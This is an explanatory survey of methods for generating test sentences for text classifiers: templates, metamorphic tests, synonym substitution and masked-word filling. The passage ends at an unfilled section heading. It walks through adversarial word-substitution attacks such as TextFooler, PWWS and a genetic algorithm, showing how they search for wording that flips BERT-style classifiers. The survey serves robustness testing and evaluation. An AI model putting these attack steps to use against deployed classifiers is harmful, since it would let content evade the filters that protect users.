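# Generating test sentences for text classifiers: templates, mask-filling, gradient methods and rewriters compared

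## What a behavioural test is and what its sentences must satisfy

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a customer review, a topic for a news story, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. A behavioural test checks a classifier, called the model under test, by feeding it sentences and observing its output. The tester already knows the correct label for each sentence or can work it out from how the sentence was produced. Writing test sentences by hand is slow, so researchers have built several ways of generating them automatically, but these methods sometimes produce a sentence whose supposedly correct label is wrong.

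Developers more often check a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data. They set aside part of a labelled collection, train the classifier on the rest, and measure how often it labels the set-aside examples correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons not to rely on this check alone. Held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples and share its biases, so a shortcut that worked in training also works on them. And a single percentage doesn't show where the errors are.

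Ribeiro and colleagues' clearest case is negation. They tested two film-review sentiment classifiers built on the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. On held-out reviews containing a negation, the two were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. The researchers also wrote sentences about airlines that negate something positive after a neutral interruption, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". The BERT classifier got 74.0% of these wrong and the RoBERTa classifier 30.2%. They probably did better on the reviews because a review can contain "not" and still make its verdict clear in other words. The change of subject from films to airlines is a less likely explanation, because the same classifiers failed only 0.0% and 0.2% of the time on short airline sentences with a plain sentiment word and no negation.

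Much newer models have a similar fault. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied question answering rather than classification. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?". The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which counts against treating confident correct answers as a sign of understanding.

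### Three types of test and the failure rate

Behavioural testing comes from software engineering, where it is also called black-box testing. The tester compares inputs with outputs and ignores the code in between. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the idea to language in CheckList, a method and toolkit with three types of test. The figures below come from their trial of a sentiment classifier sold by Google.

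A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels that all test one skill, much like a unit test for a single function of a program. For example, "I didn't love the food" should be classified as negative. Google's classifier got 76.4% of a set of such negated sentences wrong.

The other two types start from an existing sentence, called the seed sentence, and make a change to it, called the perturbation. In an invariance test, the change should not affect the classifier's answer. Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet about where an airline should fly next does not change the tweet's sentiment, yet swapping place names changed the Google classifier's answer in 20.8% of cases. In a directional test, the change should move the answer in a stated direction or to a stated label. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment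 more positive, but adding phrases like this did so in 34.6% of cases.

Each of these percentages is a failure rate, the number of failed tests divided by the number of tests run. The tester partly decides what counts as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, counted an invariance test as failed only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The failure rate differs from the label-flip rate, which is the share of test sentences that a classifier puts in a different class from the seed. A flip is a failure in an invariance test but a pass in a directional test that aims at the opposite label.

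Invariance and directional tests descend from metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output nobody can cheaply establish. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem, and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe the way round it: check a relation between several outputs, and leave open whether any one of them is correct. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the relation as an implication. With f for the model under test, x₁ for the seed and x₂ for the changed sentence, a paraphrase test says:

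x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂)

A tester can check this on any unlabelled text, but two wrong answers may agree and so pass the test. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on three large language models, using labelled data so that they could see what the method missed. The average failure rate was 18%. In roughly 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the answer to the original input was wrong. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation broke. If the test itself was sound, such a failure points to a fault that the labels on the original inputs would not have exposed.

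### One seed sentence, and a test that goes wrong

The running example, a sentence from Yelp reviews labelled negative, comes from *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020): "I am very disappointed with the service." A program might make the following three tests from it.

| Test | Test sentence | Expected label | Label a reader would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid invariance test | I am very dissatisfied with the service. | negative | negative |
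| Valid directional test | I am very pleased with the service. | positive | positive |
| Invalid invariance test | I am very impressed with the service. | negative | positive |

A program can easily make the mistake in the bottom row. When replacing one word with another that fits the sentence, it may well choose "impressed" but keep the old label, "negative". A classifier that correctly outputs "positive" would then fail the test, while a worse one that ignores the new word and outputs "negative" would pass.

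A test has label validity when its expected label is the one a competent human reader would give. When the expected label is wrong and the classifier is right, the reported failure is a false alarm. Validity depends on both the sentence and the expected label. For example, "I am very impressed with the service" is a valid directional test with "positive" as its target.

False alarms are common enough that a failure rate can't be read directly as an error rate. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 reported failures by hand and judged 62% of them real. The most common cause of the false alarms was a change of the wrong size, too large where the test expected the same answer or too small where it expected a different one. One "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a human reader might not recognise either. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in these experiments,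 reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Cho and colleagues argue that some of this is unavoidable. In ordinary software a relation can be exact. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x, and there is only one way to turn x into −x. "Replace a word with a synonym" is more of a guideline, which can be carried out in many ways, some of them bad.

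Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, show that filtering out invalid test sentences can greatly reduce the reported failure rate. Their classifiers had test accuracies between 83% and 96%. In one setting, they deleted the word that most influenced a film-review classifier's decision, and the classifier changed its answer on 17.57% of the resulting sentences. After an automatic filter removed sentences that drifted in meaning or read badly, only 1.71% counted as failures. This drop is unsurprising because the most influential word in a review often carries the opinion. For deletions of this kind, the filter was, if anything, too lenient. It passed 37.5% of the sentences in a sample, but human annotators judged only 19.3% of that sample both fluent and true to their original label, so the true failure rate may well be lower than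 1.71%.

### When the true label must stay and when it must change

For the two perturbation tests, validity makes opposite demands. Write O(x) for the label that a competent reader would give to sentence x, and x′ for the changed sentence. An invariance test is valid only if O(x′) = O(x). A directional test aimed at a new label is valid only if O(x′) is that new label, and so O(x′) ≠ O(x). (Some directional tests ask for less. The one with "You are lame." requires only that the addition does not make the tweet friendlier.)

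The corresponding faults are also opposites. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call an altered input fickle when the classifier's answer changes but the true label does not, and obstinate when the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. They create fickle cases with synonyms and obstinate cases with antonyms, and acknowledge that either method can fail. Replacing "race" with the synonym "competition" turns "the whole race of human kind" into "the whole competition of human kind", which loses the original meaning. Replacing "great" with the antonym "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" does not change whether the sentence implies that we should have some outdoor activities, because the implication depends on the second half of the sentence.

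Sentences with the same meaning usually have the same correct label, but not always. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an exception in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A milder version of the problem occurs in sentiment classification. Zheng and colleagues say "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should receive the same label, which is fair if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. But a classifier that returns a score would be correct to give the second sentence a higher one.

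Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, break validity into three conditions. They test language models that grade other text, but the scheme carries over to classifiers without difficulty. The expectation must suit the task (A), the text must actually make the intended change (Z), and the expectation must apply to that particular case (I). The "impressed" sentence fails on Z, because a change meant to preserve the sentiment reversed it. The weather sentence fails on I: the antonym went in as planned, on a task where antonyms usually matter, and this time it did not matter. The probability that a generated test is valid is then a product,

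Pr(valid) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z given A) × Pr(I given A and Z)

so moderate error rates add up quickly. With each factor at 0.9, more than a quarter of the tests are invalid.

A classifier needs both kinds of perturbation test, because one that labelled every sentence "negative" would pass every invariance test. Chen and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to withstand synonym swaps when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of inputs on which synonym swaps could change its answer fell from 36% to 11%, but the share on which an antonym that should have changed its answer failed to do so rose from 56% to 63%. With RoBERTa the second figure rose from 56% to 67%. A tester who ran only invariance tests would have recorded the synonym training as pure improvement. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial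 Perturbations*, had already found that defences against one of these faults make the other worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software for testing models that grade text, which includes both inverted answers that should change the grade and layout changes that should not.

### Fluency and diversity

Fluency is how much a sentence reads like text a person would write. Deleting "disappointed" from the seed leaves "I am very with the service", which no customer would write. If a classifier mislabels that sentence, the broken grammar may be the cause, so the tester learns little about how the classifier handles ordinary reviews. A sentence can keep its label without being fluent. When Chen and Besenk inserted words at random, human annotators judged that 81.0% of the sampled sentences kept their label but only 21.7% were fluent. Some tests don't need fluent sentences. A test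 of robustness to typing errors damages the text on purpose, and the errors should be of a kind that real users make.

Diversity is how much the test sentences made from one seed differ from each other. Putting "pleased", "happy" and "impressed" in the same slot gives three sentences that test almost the same thing. Madaan and colleagues generated "I am very pleased to get a good service" from the same seed, which at least varies the construction. Diversity matters because faults can be narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a classifier may handle some forms of negation and fail on others. In their user study, people who had the right idea for a test often missed the bug because their examples were too alike.

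These qualities conflict. Changing "the service" to "this service" is a safe invariance test because it preserves the label and the grammar, but it will seldom uncover a fault in the classifier. Rewriting the whole sentence gives more variety but is more likely to change the correct label.

### Test sentences and adversarial examples

Much of the work on generating test sentences developed alongside work on adversarial examples, and the two are easy to confuse. Morris and colleagues define an adversarial example in text as a perturbation that fools the model and also meets constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and looking unmodified. A test sentence does not have to fool the model, so it qualifies before anyone runs the classifier and still qualifies if the classifier labels it correctly.

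*Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) separates average-case tests, which take the mean result over all the candidate sentences made from a seed, from worst-case tests, which keep only the candidate on which the model does worst. Suppose each of a hundred seeds has ten candidates, and the classifier fails on exactly one of each seed's ten. The average-case failure rate is 10%, the share of candidates the classifier gets wrong, and the worst-case rate is 100%, the share of seeds with at least one failure.

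Selecting sentences on which a classifier appears to fail also selects invalid sentences. Suppose five of a hundred candidates have the wrong expected label, and a good classifier labels those five correctly but makes real errors on five others. A search for failures will return ten sentences, half of them false alarms. Tan and colleagues note that early attacks counted any drop in accuracy as success, even where the meaning and the correct answer had changed, and so overestimated how well they worked. When Morris and colleagues tightened one synonym attack to match human judgements of meaning and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Madaan and colleagues show an adversarial method turning the seed into "I am very witty with the service". It is hard to say what label a reader should give that sentence, and without a correct label the classifier's output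 can't be counted as an error.

### Terms and methods

Descriptions of the methods use four terms from machine learning. A token is the unit of text a model reads, a whole word or a piece of one. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, arranged so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" are also used in similar ways, which makes it harder to find synonyms using embeddings. A gradient measures how much, and in which direction, a model's output would change if each number going into it changed very slightly, so it can help identify the words on which a decision depends. A masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Given "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa predicts "enjoyed", "liked" and "loved", but also "regret".

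The methods fall into four families. With templates and word substitution, a person writes sentence patterns or replacement rules, and a program applies them. Mask-filling hides a word of the seed sentence and uses a masked language model to generate replacements. Gradient methods use a classifier's gradient to choose which words to change, or to steer a text generator towards a wanted label. Rewriters are text-generating models that take the whole seed sentence and write a changed version. They are either trained on examples of such changes (fine-tuning) or given a written instruction (prompting).

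## Templates and word substitution

A template is a sentence with gaps, plus lists of words to fill them. Word substitution instead starts from an existing sentence and replaces some of its words. CheckList offers both methods.

### The CheckList matrix

A CheckList user starts with an empty table. Each row is a capability, meaning a language skill the task may require, and each column is one of the three test types. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten initial rows: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors and irrelevant additions, named entities (people and places), fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The user then writes one or more tests for each cell that makes sense. In the table for Google's sentiment classifier, for example, negation has a minimum functionality test but no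 invariance test, presumably because inserting a negation usually changes the sentiment.

For the other two columns, CheckList has ready-made perturbations. One swaps two neighbouring letters, which turns "thanks" into "thakns". Others replace a person's name or a place name, or add a random web address to a tweet. In the *CheckList* documentation (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), one command turns "John is a man" into "Ian is a man" and another turns it into "John is not a man". Only the name change keeps the meaning, so the tester has to match each perturbation with a suitable expectation. The expectation can be a small function that returns a pass, a fail or "does not apply".

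The toolkit also supplies word lists, including first and last names, cities, countries, nationalities and religions. The names and places come from Wikidata, so they are skewed towards names that appear on Wikipedia. Some lists are sorted by country, so a template can pair a French name with a French city. A user who needs more words can generate suggestions with RoBERTa.

### One template and its 150 sentences

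One template from Ribeiro and colleagues is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." A tester might list three negations ("didn't", "don't", "can't say I"), five positive verbs ("love", "like", "enjoy", "admire", "appreciate") and ten nouns ("food", "flight", "service" and so on). The program then fills the template with every combination of one entry from each list (the Cartesian product), which gives 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I appreciate the service".

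The tester doesn't have to label these 150 sentences one by one, because the template always negates a positive verb and the expected label is therefore always negative. But one bad list entry can give many sentences the wrong label. If the tester adds "miss" to the positive verbs, thinking of "I miss that airline", the program generates 30 more sentences, including "I didn't miss the flight", which is good news. A classifier that doesn't label that sentence negative is right, but the test counts its answer as an error.

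The sentences also all have the same structure, and the noun has almost no bearing on the sentiment. In effect the test has 15 pairs of negation and verb, each repeated ten times. Failures therefore tend to come in blocks, and the failure rate for the same classifier can change greatly with the tester's choice of phrases. If "can't say I" is the only phrase in the test that the classifier mishandles, it fails 50 of the 150 sentences, or 33.3%. If the tester drops that phrase, the rate falls to zero. If the tester instead adds two more phrases that the classifier mishandles, the rate rises to 60%.

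The choice of template can affect the results as much as the word lists do. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports failure rates for GPT-2 Small, an early text generator, where a failure means that the model's bias towards the original fact outweighed the negation. The rate was 24.57% on a template about driving vehicles, 60.28% on one about abilities, and 100% on templates about capital cities and about what people like.

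*SYNTHEVAL* (2024) reports a similar all-or-nothing result for two sentiment classifiers. RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 92.4% and 91.0% on a standard set of film-review sentences. On two comparison templates whose correct label was positive, RoBERTa was right almost every time, while DistilBERT was right 0.67% and 0.00% of the time. When a classifier gets every sentence from one template wrong, the errors probably come mostly from a single fault.

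*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) criticises templates for this lack of variety. But when only one gap in a sentence changes, a tester can see which word causes the failure. Ribeiro and colleagues filled "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}" with words for groups of people, in sentences that should all be neutral. The commercial classifiers passed. BERT always classified the sentence as negative when the word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

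### Failure rates from 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their sentiment tests on products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. The table shows some of the products' failure rates at that time, in per cent, with those of the BERT and RoBERTa film-review classifiers for comparison.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
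|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

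The commercial products failed the plane sentence almost every time, even though the test accepted either "positive" or "neutral". BERT had the same problem and RoBERTa did not, although the two models had the same training data and similar held-out accuracy (92.7% and 94.8%).

The failure rate of 98.4% in the bottom row is mostly because the test required a neutral answer, which the classifier was not trained to give. The film-review data had only positive and negative labels, so for BERT and RoBERTa the researchers counted a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds as neutral.

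The expected labels should also be checked. Ribeiro and colleagues' printed results give "negative" as the expected label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." The error is presumably only in the printed example, because RoBERTa failed just 3.0% of that set, which would be very unlikely if many of its labels were reversed.

Negation remains hard for newer models. Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o make small changes to existing test items, had people check the results, and tested eight models on them, from BERT to GPT-5. They counted how often a change flipped the result, making a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. When the task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to, negation flipped the result for 24.4% of items on average and spelling errors for 5.5%. GPT-5's rate for negation was 22.4%, hardly better than BERT's 25.5%. When the task was to find names in text, the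 rate for negation was only 7.4%. Swapping in names and places from under-represented regions had the highest rate, 25.8%, but most of those swaps made the names easier to find.

### Replacing words in existing sentences

A template can only produce sentences of a kind the tester has thought of. Synonym substitution starts from real text, such as customer reviews, and makes an invariance test by exchanging words for others with the same meaning. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines the possible test sentences formally. Let S(w) be the set of synonyms for a word w. For a seed x with words w₁ to w_N, the variants are

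S_adv(x) = { w₁′ … w_N′ : each wᵢ′ is either wᵢ itself or a word in S(wᵢ) }

and a fully robust classifier gives every variant the same correct label as x. This set grows very quickly. A review with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6¹⁰ variants, about 60 million. No tester will run them all, so the method needs a way to choose.

Word substitution also needs a source of synonyms. WordNet, a large hand-built database of English, groups words by meaning, but a program that looks up a word may choose a synonym for the wrong meaning. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used WordNet. In one of its examples, "funny as hell" in a film review became "laughable as hell", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. "Laughable" is usually an insult when said of a film, and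 the review is still positive only because it goes on to call the film "highly recommended". In another example, "publishing tools" became "publication tools", which is merely awkward.

The alternative is to replace a word with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding. This covers words that WordNet treats poorly, but it can suggest antonyms, because opposites have similar embeddings. *CluCERT* (2025) combines WordNet with embedding neighbours and specialist word lists.

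### What counter-fitting does to antonyms

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Substituting "cheaper" or "inexpensive" would reverse the meaning of a complaint about prices.

Their remedy, called counter-fitting, moves the finished embeddings around using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let d be the distance between two word vectors, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The procedure makes the following total as small as it can:

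cost = Σ max(0, 1 − d) over antonym pairs
  + Σ d over synonym pairs
  + Σ max(0, d − d_old) over pairs that were neighbours at the start

The antonym term pushes the vectors of opposites apart. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and they add 0.7 to the loss. They add nothing once their vectors are at right angles. The synonym term pulls the vectors of synonyms together. The last term adds a penalty when words that were close in the original embedding move apart, which preserves what the embedding had learned from ordinary text. The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop.

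After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer included opposites, though "afford" is not a synonym. Counter-fitting also raised the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only WordNet's antonyms raised it to 0.52, so much of the benefit came from pushing opposites apart.

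The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Counter-fitting does not directly move a pair missing from the lists. The pair may still move because its neighbours do, and five of the eight serious errors that Mrkšić and colleagues saw corrected involved unlisted pairs. But "bride" and "groom" stayed too close together, as did "breakfast" and "dinner". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) attributes a weakness of the method to moving the two words of a pair without considering their resulting positions relative to other words. Counter-fitting also has no specific way to handle pairs like "funny" and "laughable", which are close in meaning but differ in attitude.

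### TextFooler step by step

Counter-fitted embeddings became a standard part of synonym attacks. The best-known attack that uses them, TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019, *Is BERT Really Robust?*), is designed to change a classifier's answer by replacing as few words as possible. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its code or gradients.

TextFooler first ranks the words of the seed by importance, scoring each word by how far the probability of the correct label falls when the word is deleted. If the deletion changes the predicted label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability. In an example with invented probabilities, a classifier gives "I am very disappointed with the service" a 0.95 probability of being "negative". Deleting "service" lowers this to 0.93, so "service" scores 0.02. Deleting "disappointed" lowers it to 0.40 and raises the probability of "positive" from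 0.05 to 0.60, so "disappointed" scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. TextFooler then removes very common words such as "the" from the ranking and starts with the highest-scoring word that remains.

For that word, it collects up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 from the counter-fitted embeddings and discards any with a different part of speech. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It drops sentences that fall below a set similarity and runs the classifier on the rest.

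If any candidates change the classifier's answer, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most and goes on to the next word. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.91 with "dissatisfied" and 0.62 with "saddened". Neither changes the answer, so the sentence becomes "I am very saddened with the service" and the search moves to "service". If TextFooler runs out of words, it fails on that seed.

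This rule makes it more likely that a sentence's label will no longer be correct after the substitution. The program picks the candidate that the classifier scores as least negative, and that score is often correct. The search therefore favours words with a weaker or different meaning, which the similarity checks have to reject.

The attack greatly reduced the accuracy of the classifiers of its day. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed. On Yelp reviews it fell from 97.0% to 6.6%, after an average of 827 queries to the classifier per review. The ranking step accounted for much of the drop. When Jin and colleagues chose the positions at random but kept the rest of the method and the share of words changed, BERT still classified 68.3% of the film reviews correctly.

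The sentence-similarity check made the attack harder but improved the sentences. Without it, accuracy fell further, to 6.2%, but the replacements were worse. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", for example, the program replaced "expressive" with "diction", where the full method had used "affective". A reviewer wouldn't write either version. Jin and colleagues list other errors that got through, including "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where "testify" replaced "shows" in the wrong sense. Sometimes the replacement is too specific for the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in "a kid is running", for example, produces a sentence that no longer follows from one about a running kid.

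### PWWS and the genetic attack

Ren and colleagues' method, known as PWWS, is also greedy, meaning that it makes one replacement at a time and never goes back. It differs from TextFooler mainly in how it orders the words. For each word it first finds the WordNet synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and records the size of the drop, ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency, which is how far the probability falls when an unknown token takes the word's place. It then replaces words in order of

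H = softmax(saliency) × ΔP

where softmax rescales the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. A word comes early if it matters to the classifier and also has a damaging synonym. PWWS treats names separately. It may replace a place name, for example, with the place name that occurs most often in texts of other classes. That is a risky choice in a topic classifier, where a place can be part of what makes a story world news.

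Greedy methods can get stuck because two replacements that have little effect separately may change the classifier's label together. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which maintains many candidate sentences at once. Its basic step picks a word at random, takes up to eight counter-fitted neighbours, keeps the four that a language model rates most plausible in context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The algorithm creates its first generation by applying this step to the seed sentence 60 separate times.

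The program then creates the next generation of sentences, keeping the best one unchanged. For each of the others, it draws two parent sentences, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier. It takes each word from one parent or the other at random, so "I am really disappointed with the service" and "I am very dissatisfied with the service" could produce "I am really dissatisfied with the service". It then replaces one more word in each new sentence. The process runs for up to 20 generations.

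On film reviews, this changed the output of a 90%-accurate classifier for 97% of the seeds, with 14.7% of the words replaced on average. Applying the basic step greedily succeeded for only 52% of the seeds and replaced 19% of the words. In one successful case, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", and the classifier labelled the review positive, though a reader would not.

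The better search takes longer. The genetic attack took 43.5 seconds on one graphics processor for each film review it attacked successfully. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), which applies a similar algorithm to explanations of classifiers, reports that it took about 250% more time per example than greedy search, even with a population of only ten. The language-model check removes about 65% of the candidate words on average, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020).

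All three methods combine the same kinds of parts: a goal, a way to transform words, a set of constraints and a search method. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, implements them as combinations of these parts. Recent papers still use them. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a defence against the library's default versions of TextFooler and PWWS, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) again uses a genetic algorithm.

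### Random substitution and search

Each of these methods searches for a failure and stops when it finds one. A tester could instead substitute synonyms at random and count how often the classifier's prediction changes. The two procedures give very different failure rates for the same classifier.

The random baselines in the attack papers don't show this difference well, because they are only partly random. Jin and colleagues chose positions at random but still picked the most damaging replacement. Ren and colleagues chose synonyms at random but kept replacing words until the classifier's answer changed. That took one film-review classifier from 86.55% accuracy to 45.36%, with 22.01% of the words replaced. (PWWS took it to 5.50% with 3.81% replaced.)

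In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) allowed up to five synonyms per word and changes to at most a quarter of the words in a text. For each of 1,000 texts, they drew 5,000 variants at random and calculated the share that the classifier still labelled correctly. With that many draws, the estimate has a 99.5% probability of being within 0.025 of the true share.

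When BERT classified long film reviews, their search found a failing variant for 89.9% of the reviews, changing about 4.5 words on average. Such failures were usually rare among the possible variants, since for 90.66% of reviews BERT correctly labelled more than nine in ten of the random variants.

This is the gap between average-case and worst-case tests again, on a much larger scale. Suppose a review has 60 million variants and BERT fails on one in a thousand. There are 60,000 failing variants that a search could find, but a single random draw has only a 0.1% chance of hitting one. If a tester draws 100 variants and counts the review as failed when any of them fails, the review has about a 10% chance of failing.

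A rate from random substitution estimates how often the classifier would err if synonyms varied at random. It is only a rough guide to errors in use, because customers don't choose their words at random. A rate from a search is a worst-case rate, and it depends on how good the search is. When Yang and colleagues gave TextFooler the same candidates and constraints as their own method, TextFooler found failures for 71.4% of the reviews and their method for 89.9%. If the failing variants are valid tests, each figure is a lower bound on the share of reviews that have one. Only an exhaustive check can show that a review has no failing variant, and it is slow. Yang and colleagues could certify that BERT withstood every change of up to three words on 61.52% of a sample of long reviews, at an average of almost two hours per certified review.

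CheckList's name and place swaps are a form of random substitution, since the program picks the new name without looking at the classifier's answer. Google's 20.8% failure rate on place names is therefore more worrying than it looks, because these failures turned up without a search and an ordinary customer could cause one by mentioning a different destination.

Sentences found by search are also less useful for comparing classifiers, because the classifier that the search targeted will look far worse on them than the others, even if it is better overall. Jin and colleagues took altered film reviews that had fooled one classifier and gave them to two others, which still labelled between 74.9% and 90.2% of them correctly. For a fair comparison, a tester has to repeat the search for each classifier with the same candidates and number of queries, or use templates and random substitutions that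 favour none of them.

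## Filling masked words with a language model

A synonym list offers the same replacements for a word whatever sentence it appears in. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where word-by-word substitution may replace "poor" with "broke". A masked language model is unlikely to make that mistake, because it predicts a word from its neighbours, and "broke" is an odd way to describe restaurant service. However, "terrible" and "excellent" both fit the gap well, and "excellent" reverses the meaning of the sentence.

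### How the model proposes a replacement

The program replaces one token of the seed with a mask, giving the masked sentence x̃. The model then computes a probability p(z | x̃) for every candidate token z in its vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in a common version of BERT. These probabilities add up to 1. The program either draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities or takes the k most probable ones (the top k).

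For "I am very ___ with the service", the output might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| pleased | 0.26 |
| happy | 0.22 |
| impressed | 0.14 |
| satisfied | 0.10 |
| disappointed | 0.09 |
| unhappy | 0.03 |
| all other tokens | 0.16 |

With k = 3, the program gets "pleased", "happy" and "impressed", the same three replacements that Madaan and colleagues show for this seed. All three turn the complaint into a compliment. Random draws do little better. If the program rejects the original word, "disappointed", the four positive words have 0.72 of the remaining 0.91 probability, so at least 79% of draws reverse the sentiment.

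A better language model would not solve this. Masking "disappointed" in the complaint and "pleased" in the matching compliment leaves the same sentence, so the model must return the same probabilities for both. It can infer the hidden word only from the other words. If the review went on to describe cold food and an hour's wait, "disappointed" and "unhappy" would become more probable, but short sentences often lack such clues.

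### Random masks, and suggestions that a person sorts

The simplest method masks a word at random. The baseline that Madaan and colleagues call Masked-LM keeps the first two words of the seed as context, masks one of the others and inserts BERT's prediction. It uses no filter, similarity threshold or information from the model under test. The running example has five words after "I am", so it masks "disappointed" one time in five. With the invented probabilities, about 16% of the test sentences would reverse the complaint.

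Many of the baseline's outputs keep the label because the mask misses the opinion word. For example, "The beer is awful" became "The beer smelled awful", which is a sound invariance test. But when the mask covered the opinion word, "It is extremely inconvenient" became "It is extremely beautiful", which flips the label. "Our waitress was very friendly" became "Our waitress was very !" because punctuation marks are also tokens and the program had no rule to exclude them.

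In CheckList, a person decides where the mask goes and sorts the words that RoBERTa suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues sort the suggestions for "I really ___ the flight" into positive, negative and neutral lists, which they can reuse in other tests. Sorting deals with reversed labels because "regret" goes into the negative list, and sentences built from that list have "negative" as their expected label. Gaps like the one in "This is a good ___" need no sorting, because "good" makes the sentence positive with almost any noun that RoBERTa suggests.

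For perturbations, the tester can keep only suggestions that WordNet lists as synonyms of the original word. This limits changes in meaning, while RoBERTa filters out synonyms that don't fit the sentence. CheckList sets no similarity threshold. The tester can also mask only words that carry no sentiment. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' invariance tests, "the nightmare continues" became "our nightmare continues". Such swaps changed the answers of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's classifiers in 9.4%, 16.2% and 12.4% of cases, respectively.

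Madaan and colleagues' comparison includes a baseline named after CheckList that runs without human involvement. It masks a random word after the first three words of a sentence and accepts RoBERTa's suggestion, which turned "The beer is awful" into "The beer is delicious". The baseline's results are therefore a poor guide to what a tester would get from CheckList itself.

### BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE

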